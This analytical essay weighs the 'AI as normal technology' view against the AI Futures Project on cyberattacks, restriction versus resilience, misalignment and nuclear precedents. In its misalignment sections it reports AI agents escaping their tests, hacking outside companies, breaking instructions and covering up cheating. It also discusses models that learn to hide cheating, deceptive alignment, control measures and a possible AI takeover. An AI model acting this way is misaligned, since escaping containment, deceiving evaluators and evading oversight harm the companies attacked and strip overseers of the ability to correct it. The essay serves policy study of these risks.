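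Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They described cyberoffence as an urgent risk because AI agents can carry out attacks on their own. They now find it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence is strong enough for urgent action. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, because they paid too little attention to its "jaggedness," the variation in its abilities across fields.

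The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) cites the Morris worm of 1988 as a precedent for what might be about to happen. A 23-year-old graduate student released a self-copying program to gauge the size of the network, and a bug made it spread so fast that within hours it reached some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. System administrators and researchers, most of them strangers to one another, had to contain it. The comparison fits the normal-technology view because the internet recovered, but the defence came after the damage.

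Their September essay also describes most cybercriminals as surprisingly low-tech, and says they are held back by the difficulty of profiting from a break-in rather than by the break-in itself. If so, cheap exploits will add less to ordinary crime than expected. But this offers little reassurance about an attacker who wants to shut down a power grid and doesn't need to make money from it.

### The PHP flaws

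A fairly direct test came a month later, on October 21, 2026, when the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites reportedly use. According to Sundararajan's *Black October* (2026), researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. Two security groups, both defenders, finally did so with AI and told the PHP Foundation privately so that it could prepare a fix.

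Up to this point, events had gone as Kapoor and Narayanan would hope. Then the details leaked, more than 12 hours before the fix was due. According to the Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* (2026), someone had accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, which let others reconstruct the attack with AI. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and several European government websites became unavailable. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said the company saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions.

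Attempted attacks don't always succeed, however. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode told Reuters that more disclosed flaws don't automatically mean more successful attacks, and Reuters found tentative evidence of this in the PHP case. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, argued that AI tends to find exotic bugs that criminals can't easily use. Others were much more pessimistic. According to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thought people would be able to fix all the bugs, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team expected there to be too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

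Experts disagreed about this long before October. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a decades-long debate in which scholars apparently lean towards the view that cyberspace favours attackers. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that AI only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication to give average criminals an outsized advantage. On the other side, ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* (2026) interviews Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's AI security tech lead, on why AI has so far favoured defenders. Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reports experts' view that familiar security controls can largely contain the danger. The PHP case gives some support to both sides. Defenders found the flaws first, which suggests that they have an advantage in finding bugs, but they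 still had to get a fix onto an enormous number of websites, so slow diffusion counts against the normal-technology side here.

Even a very bad year for cybersecurity might not cause mass deaths. In 2017 North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya attacks did more than $10 billion of damage within six weeks, yet an "uneasy peace" has broadly held since, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* (2025). One reason it gives is that people don't entrust human safety entirely to computers. This protection depends on limited adoption and would weaken if hospitals and power companies gave automated systems more control.

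### A disease can't be patched

Defenders have unusual advantages in software. They can fix a bug in their own code and copy the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. They can also attack their own system a million times overnight without hurting anybody. They cannot test defences against a pathogen by releasing it in a city, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. AI may shorten the design stage, but the manufacture and distribution that Sotos described would still have to follow.

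Kapoor and Narayanan want to stop a biological attack while the attacker is still trying to get materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how that written instructions don't convey, rather than rely on vaccines. This seems more promising than a race between new diseases and new vaccines, but it is a different argument from the one about software. Fuzzers helped defenders because defenders had the same tool as attackers. Screening DNA orders instead keeps attackers from getting something they need, which is in effect nonproliferation applied to physical materials rather than models.

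Normal-technology proponents could reply that materials are easier to control than information, and they say something similar about the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. The distinction is reasonable, but it means their optimism about biology depends on those physical steps staying difficult as AI improves. The success of bug-finding tools is not evidence that they will. Defenders can also patch a software flaw after the first attack and protect everyone else, but with a pathogen, responding after the first attack may be too late.

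### What restriction buys

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months, not years." The techniques for building AI are widely known, and building it requires no rare material that inspectors could guard. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce for longer would have to license model releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit paid access. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

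They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it has three features:

- It is precautionary, restricting what people may do because of harm that hasn't yet happened.
- It restricts the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

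A measure needn't have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it requires. Chip export controls and voluntary tests before release are modest on this scale. Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests could help by giving defenders time to prepare. An emergency order against open-weight models would have all three.

History gives them some reason for suspicion. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking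 and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a counterexample, in which terrorism with dynamite helped bring about an expansion of government surveillance that the public accepted.

The three features don't distinguish resilience from restriction very clearly. A law requiring DNA companies to screen every order would be precautionary, and it would burden firms that haven't harmed anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening anyway, and with good reason, because it is a small burden on most scientists and might prevent a disaster. But the same argument could support customer checks for an AI model's most dangerous capabilities.

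Their other objection is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a society relies on keeping AI scarce, one leak of a model's weights or one cheaper training method could release the capability to everyone at once, with few other defences in place. Concentrating the market also means that many products share the same flaws, as Microsoft Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. These are good reasons not to rely on restriction alone, but weaker reasons to give it up, because a government can restrict some models and fund hospital security at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restriction draws attention away from the sturdier defences. They may well be right, but that depends on how governments behave.

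### The case for holding models back

The best argument for restrictions is that defenders badly need the extra time, even if it is only months. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, a May 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, argues that Mythos could give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments had until recently. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and woke up to working exploits. The model turned known vulnerabilities into exploits 72.4% of the time. The essay concludes that defensive AI can't close the gap in time.

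Anthropic's answer was Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Google, Cisco and Microsoft access to Mythos for defensive work, along with $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, so it was offering defenders a head start rather than lasting protection. By October, Microsoft had issued its largest software update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws. Anthropic's Claude had apparently helped find many of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (2026).

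The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work. If they fixed a hypothetical 30% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, a three-month head start would let them fix about two thirds of the total. At a hypothetical 5% a month, they would fix only 14%. Restriction is therefore worth more to a society that also invests in resilience, and the two policies are less opposed than they appear in the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that restricting access may help in the short run but that Glasswing is insufficient on its own. Many of the schools, hospitals and small agencies they worry about don't have the staff to use such a tool.

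For biological weapons, restricting AI could be worthwhile even if it gave defenders no time to fix anything, because it might keep some would-be attackers from getting help at all. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. If mistakes by each of these groups can contribute to an attack, each group also has an opportunity to prevent one. Model safeguards that some people can bypass are still useful if they stop those who lack the skill to do so, and if DNA suppliers sometimes fail to catch a dangerous order.

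Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher sympathetic to open models, has tried to check whether the warnings came true. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls the podcast host Rob Wiblin saying that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had since crossed the same capability threshold. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of change, and he wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After October's run of flaws, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

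The release of GLM-5.3 is one of the few real tests of a predicted AI disaster, and so far the result favours Kapoor and Narayanan. It is less decisive than it looks, because defenders had already been using Mythos for months, and the release would also have been uneventful if that head start had worked. The result has no bearing on biological weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan's position against restriction has become harder to defend since 2025. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called limits on the spread of bug-finding AI counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes." They now think it may be changing. Their case against restrictions in cybersecurity therefore depends more on the claims that restrictions don't last and that they burden everyone else.

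### Who pays for resilience

Resilience needs a government that can pass laws, fund defences, coordinate its agencies, and quickly get warnings to the people who need them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government's record on resilience is underwhelming. They think this explains much of the appeal of restrictions, which a president can impose on a few companies without waiting for Congress. They had already written in 2025 that governments were thought to be massively underinvesting in areas such as pandemic prevention.

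They count it as an advantage that resilience places no burden on AI companies, but the burden then falls on others. Volunteers did much of the work of patching PHP, as Sundararajan points out, and the official fix left out older versions that many sites still used. The workload is growing quickly. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) cites a calculation by Yahoo Finance that the US government's database gained nearly 17,500 new software flaws in October, about four times as many as a year earlier. Each patch can also break something, and the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks partly blamed recent outages on patching and other changes. Unlike banks, small school districts mostly can't hire people to deal with all this.

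So there is a risk of comparing resilience under a competent government with restriction under a clumsy one. Kapoor and Narayanan are aware of this risk, but they choose resilience because they think ordinary policymaking is worth repairing. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. In December 2026, almost eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the cybersecurity policy expert Nick Leiserson was still asking two House subcommittees for leadership from Congress "to shore up our institutions" (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026).

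## How normal-technology proponents answer misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many of the same defences against misalignment as against misuse, even though misalignment involves no malicious user. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the main protection lies outside the model, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, which should limit the damage whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that a misaligned system would get as far as those defences. The AI Futures Project disputed nearly all of these reasons later in 2025. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their tests at two companies, Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew part of what they had written.

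### What makes a risk speculative

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly than in everyday speech, for risks where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and more observation or research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected the astronomers' limited knowledge of that path, and further measurements resolved the question. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, however, the number mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call the astronomers' uncertainty "epistemic" and the analyst's "stochastic."

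Normal-technology proponents compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that might hit Earth, because in both cases further research could show whether the danger is real. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which seizes the world's resources to do it, including those people need to survive. The story depends on assumptions about how AI systems interpret goals and how people use those systems. Researchers can test these assumptions, which may be false for any system that people actually build.

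The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with complete knowledge of the future would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%. Facts that nobody outside a government knows, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also resolve much of the uncertainty about nuclear war. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI risk is harder to estimate, but only as a matter of degree.

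Disagreement among forecasters doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that the risk of nuclear war was easy to measure. Nobody doubts that the risk is above zero, since the weapons exist and one country has used them. So the two kinds of risk do differ, although the Taiwan example suggests that most risks are a mixture of both. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger objection when it says that Narayanan and Kapoor apply the distinction unevenly. They treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a serious concern, but nobody knows for certain that AI will erode social trust.

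It is also unclear how much the distinction should matter to a government. A 2% chance of losing a billion dollars is an expected loss of $20 million, whichever kind of uncertainty the 2% describes. The main difference is how much waiting helps. Astronomers had seven years to measure YR4's path, and measuring it did not make an impact more likely. AI developers learn about dangerous systems partly by building them, so the decisive evidence could come from the disaster itself. If catastrophic misalignment is speculative in this sense, that is a good reason to do the research quickly, but not to delay precautions until it is finished.

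Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. The AI Futures Project says they want policymakers to neglect speculative risks, but admits that this is its interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject using probability estimates to justify drastic policies, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base the estimates on. They also think some precautions do harm. Defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, and they consider concentrated power the more likely danger.

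The AI Futures Project also draws a comparison with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. The "growthers" saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. The "base-raters" thought the very bad scenarios were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. The AI Futures Project argues that the base-raters treated their uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are repeating the mistake. The project anticipates the objection that it chose a fear that came true, when it could have chosen the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that it is only asking people to act on their best guess.

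The comparison with Covid is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show how much precaution to take. By March 2020 doctors were counting cases of a disease that was already killing people, and nobody has comparable figures for AI takeovers. Stockpiling masks also didn't make other diseases more dangerous, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI to a few companies would worsen other risks. Much of this dispute is about the downsides of particular precautions, which can't be settled by a general rule about speculative risks.

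### Trust earned on small tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until long after it has performed reliably in minor matters. A system that lacks common sense will therefore fail early. For example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take the instruction literally and break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They add that even a reliable system will work among people and institutions that keep checks on important decisions, such as financial controls and safety regulations.

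The AI Futures Project answers with the case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 its developers released an update that instructed it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how literally it would follow the instruction. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. So a company can skip the early tests, and it may lose few users even after a serious public failure.

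Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations are careful by habit, but X was not careful with Grok. They could reply that the failure was visible at once and that Grok controlled nothing more important than its own posts. Both points are true and somewhat reassuring, but they don't support the claim about organisations' habits.

Careful testing on small tasks also has limits, because it is good at catching frequent failures but likely to miss rare ones, even if they are disastrous. A system that misbehaves in one task out of every 100 has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 trial tasks without a fault, while one that misbehaves in one task out of every 100,000 has a 99.7% chance. This calculation assumes that a system behaves the same way whether the stakes are low or high.

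A larger gap in the argument is that earning trust through gradual adoption protects people only against systems that somebody must adopt before they can act. An AI system can't misuse a factory until a manufacturer connects it to one. But a model in training or testing is already running on its developer's computers, and the developer has to give it tools and tasks to find out what it can do. To measure its hacking ability, for example, the developer has to let it try to hack something. The test gives the model an opportunity to cause harm before anyone has decided to trust it. If the model escapes from the developer's computers, hospitals and banks can't prevent the harm by adopting AI cautiously.

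Narayanan and Kapoor considered a similar case in 2025. Their discussion of accidents mentions an AI agent that "escapes" from a fairly obscure organisation and copies itself, which they say they will treat as a misalignment risk. But their main example of misalignment is a system that seeks more responsibility. Most of what they say about organisations and trust does not apply to an agent that has already escaped. The remaining protections are the developer's own security and the defences of whatever the agent attacks.

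### Deception and very capable adversaries

A system could also pass its early tests through deceptive alignment, in which it appears to follow its developers' intentions during evaluation but behaves harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they called deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one." Developers already look for it routinely in safety evaluations, and better AI makes it easier to detect as well as to carry out. Developers can also examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a human liar. If they miss something, the defences outside the model still apply.

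Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives a reason to think this engineering problem is unusual. Paul Christiano co-invented the training technique that made ChatGPT possible and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If developers see less cheating after a fix, they may therefore have only made it harder to detect. Engineers who repair a bridge don't have this problem, because the bridge doesn't adapt to their inspections. Security engineers are more used to adversaries that adapt, which may be why Narayanan and Kapoor borrow so much from their field.

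The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would be enough. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email will stop everyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. Ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can assume that their own spam filter isn't working against them, that no attacker will spend a state's resources on them in particular, and that the law will outlast the attacker. Spy agencies can't assume these things, so they also worry that their own staff may be secretly working for the other side. The AI Futures Project wants to treat advanced AI in the same way and avoid creating a hostile system in the first place.

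However, it concedes that control is an important part of any safety plan while AI is close to human ability, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It even accepts that control methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. So the disagreement about security is mostly about how capable AI will become.

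Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and think people can stop a very capable system from acquiring much power. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, they use this distinction to reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity can no longer stay in control. They also think people working with AI will remain a match for AI working alone in most areas that matter. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

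The second prediction matters for safety because the people who oversee an AI system can be persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control would be much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern." oliviahelens disputes both predictions, and the AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In forecasting, professional pundits might have looked unbeatable in 1980, but researchers have since found individuals who do better, and then teams of those individuals using software. This is decent evidence that the best humans at any given time are not at the limit, but it doesn't show how much room is left. The AI Futures Project admits that forecasting may be close to its ceiling.

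The AI Futures Project's preferred strategy depends on somebody knowing how to align a very capable system, but Christiano says nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. If he is right, governments and companies can't yet choose alignment over control, and will need whatever protection control can give them in the meantime.

### What changed in September 2026

The agents that broke out of their tests at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, by admitting three mistakes in their original essay. One was paying too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. In 2025 they had written that risks come primarily from deployment, but these agents caused harm even though no business had adopted them. The argument about earned trust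 does not cover harm that occurs without adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor now largely accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted to being too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had expected market forces to provide most of the pressure, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." But a model under evaluation is not yet on sale, so customers can't punish its developer by refusing to buy it. They say existing control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, as would existing norms for how organisations govern themselves. That is encouraging about the technical problem but not about how companies will behave, since OpenAI didn't use the available methods despite having more money, expertise and reason to be careful than most organisations that will ever run AI agents.

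The third mistake was to underplay how uneven AI's abilities are. This affects their case on cyberattacks and also weakens the argument about earned trust, which works best if a system becomes reliable at ordinary work before it becomes capable of anything dangerous. A model could be too unreliable to keep a company's accounts and still be expert at breaking into them. The company would decline to adopt it, but the model could still do harm.

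Their view of control has also become more conditional. In 2025 they argued that people could remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In 2026 they say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that people will be able to control more advanced agents only if they invest enough in research, in turning it into usable tools, and in getting organisations to use them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that these efforts can keep pace with AI's capabilities. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how the companies govern themselves as a key way to slow frontier AI development. They also list military AI, which the original essay left out, among the specific risks that need investment in defences.

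Narayanan and Kapoor still do not share the AI Futures Project's view, however. They think extra money will do more good in control than in alignment. They also object that many people in AI safety treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume it could do harm in endless ways. The two would rather identify each way, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and defend against it. This plan is more useful to a government than a general fear of rogue AI because it specifies what to build. But it protects only against the routes that somebody has thought of, and Narayanan and Kapoor have just admitted to underestimating one of them.

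### Warnings before serious harm

Narayanan and Kapoor are most eager to keep their "continuity hypothesis", which holds that AI systems will show bad behaviour openly while they are still far from being able to do serious harm, giving people time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they count the summer's incidents as evidence for it because the agents' behaviour became widely known, the agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the harm was relatively small. The reaction was nevertheless fierce. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

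If the hypothesis is correct, misalignment is much less frightening as a threshold-triggered risk, because smaller failures would come before any catastrophe and developers could learn from them as carmakers learn from crashes. These warnings would be useful whether or not the agents acted of their own volition. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), which is sceptical of AI doom, finds little evidence of volition in the Hugging Face case, but notes that the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Those actions are misalignment under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, which does not require volition.

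A warning also has to arrive early enough, and the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) makes the summer look less reassuring. By this account, agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and quickly reached the internet. Large waves of online activity followed in June, and the hacking of other companies in July. OpenAI gave its first, partial public account at the end of July, about two or three months after the first signs. The public learned only in August that things had been much worse than the company had implied.

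People can therefore act in time only if the gap between the first signs and serious harm is longer than the time it takes to notice the signs, disclose them and respond. If noticing and disclosing take three months and a new safety standard takes another year, the gap has to be more than 15 months. Narayanan and Kapoor hypothesize that there will be a gap, but the summer's incidents can't show how long it is. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about AI progress in general. It also expects progress to be continuous, but it compared this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous and still dangerous to ski down.

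Based on the same incidents, Christiano thinks the interval between warning and disaster may be very short. He says the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Continuity could also hold in his scenario, since the world would have had its warning in 2026.

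An AI system that caused a catastrophe without any similar failures beforehand would be the clearest refutation of the continuity hypothesis, but by then it would be too late to change course. Two other findings would be more useful because they could come before a disaster, and either would count heavily against relying on early warnings. One is that a system had misbehaved for a long time without anyone noticing, even if it had done little damage. The other is that a new model could do serious harm when its predecessor, with the same faults, could do almost none.

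The incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence for continuity than they appear, because people hear mostly about the agents that get caught. Agents that were bad at hiding their traces would make the news whether or not others were hiding successfully. Christiano's observation about penalised cheating implies that a year without incidents would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that developers had fixed the problem or that the systems had become better at concealing it. Anyone testing the hypothesis has to decide in advance what such a year would show.

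They would also have to define "serious harm." Hacking a company is a crime, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe the damage from the summer's incidents as relatively small. If an agent later shut down a hospital's computers for a day, the hypothesis's supporters could easily call that only a warning too. Without a fixed threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage, they could reconcile almost any event short of a catastrophe with the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis also requires companies to report their failures. Both sides already support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

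Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains an open question whether the public reaction will meaningfully change how AI companies behave, and they call this a test of how useful their framework is. If the companies carry on as before, the continuity hypothesis could still be correct, but the warnings would have made little difference.

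## Nuclear weapons, reactors and high-containment laboratories as precedents

Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on history in their forecast. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to follow the well-established patterns of earlier technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. Their main example, electricity, took effect slowly, but some technologies, such as nuclear weapons and laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, can do their worst harm without most people ever using them. Nuclear reactors, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer as a comparison for accidents, are a more complicated case.

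### Weapons that no economy had to adopt

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. By the end of that year, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. No business has ever adopted nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have them. Those countries now hold about 12,000 warheads, and a large war between two of these countries could cause famine in countries that have none.

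Nuclear weapons are good evidence that a technology can cause mass harm before it is widely adopted. They are weaker evidence that one person could cause such harm, because the project that built the first bombs employed more than 100,000 people. The first bombs could destroy a city, but endangering the whole world took thousands of warheads and the missiles to carry them, which the American and Soviet governments built up over about two decades. The danger depended heavily on the number of weapons, which a survey of business adoption would not have measured.

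Governments have kept nuclear weapons scarce, mainly because uranium is hard to enrich. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. Engineers raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much takes about 5,000 units of separation work, and an early type of centrifuge does about one unit a year. A government that wants one bomb a year therefore needs about 5,000 of these centrifuges and a large building to house them.

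This gives inspectors something to look for. They also measure how much uranium enters and leaves each declared plant, and they use seals and cameras to monitor what stays there. They don't catch everything, and Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

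In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable. They attribute this to the uranium bottleneck, the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They also think the toll was enormous. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, for example, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Governments had to build this system only once, but Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each powerful new digital technology would bring demands for another, until governments had permanent control over what people may build, publish and research.

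AI has no close equivalent of enriched uranium, although training a frontier model does take a very large number of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The bigger difference is that copying a model costs almost nothing. Each additional bomb needs its own uranium, but a developer needs the training chips only once, and anyone who obtains the weights can then make as many copies as they like. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive and take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The recipient would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

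The cost of getting a bomb has also been unusually stable. Better designs use less uranium than the Hiroshima bomb did, but only a few times less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier for AI. If, for illustration, the cost of training a model with some dangerous capability halved every year, a capability that cost $1 billion at first would cost about $1 million ten years later. A government that monitored only billion-dollar projects would then miss nearly everyone able to build it.

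The nuclear record shows that governments can sometimes keep a dangerous technology scarce. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do after a model's weights had leaked. Before a leak, though, the nuclear comparison is better than Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because one company holds the weights and can guard them much as a government guards plutonium.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer reactors

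Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country that regulates civilian AI badly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so it gains little by being more reckless than its neighbours. Nuclear reactors followed this pattern. Countries didn't race to build them, and accidents caused a powerful public backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely limited the industry.

A reactor accident can also harm other countries, however. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government had still not announced it two days later, when a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a power plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. British authorities restricted sheep sales from some upland farms until 2012 because of the fallout. The worst of the harm was in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that accidents are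 *primarily* local, but countries that had no say in the reactor's design also suffered some of the consequences.

They also mention a possible exception, in which governments in a great-power conflict accept more accidents at home so that their AI industry can win abroad. In 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI, and observed that the rhetoric about a race between the United States and China concerned developing models. That is less reassuring now that AI agents have broken out of tests during development, because accidents can happen before a model is adopted.

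### How often reactors fail, and how badly

About 440 power reactors are in operation worldwide. Experts advising the IAEA set a safety target for existing plants of less than one case of severe core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and may melt, in every 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If every reactor only just met this target, then:

expected accidents per year = 440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044

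This is one accident about every 23 years. The interval depends equally on the number of reactors and on how safe each one is:

| Reactors in operation | Yearly chance of severe core damage per reactor | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 1 in 10,000 | 23 years |
| 220 | 1 in 10,000 | 45 years |
| 880 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 years |
| 440 | 1 in 100,000 | 227 years |

The world's power reactors have operated for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so the target rate implies about two severe accidents so far. The best-known are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. (Several early reactors also had partial meltdowns, so a broader count would be higher.) Three accidents is unremarkable, since the chance of three or more at the target rate is about one in three. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which makes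 five meltdowns in total, and the chance of five or more is only about 5%. That calculation treats the reactors as independent, but a single tsunami cut off the power to all three at Fukushima.

The record looks worse for accidents that release a lot of radiation. The same experts wanted these to be at least ten times rarer than core damage, which would mean at most 0.2 of them on average in 20,000 years of reactor operation. There have been two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of two or more at the target rate is about 2%. One likely reason for the excess is that engineers can calculate the probability only of failures they think of. At Fukushima, they designed the defences for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that hit the plant.

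Estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl vary widely. About 30 people died within months, most of them from acute radiation sickness. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. A 2006 study led by Elisabeth Cardis projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, and Greenpeace put the number above 90,000.

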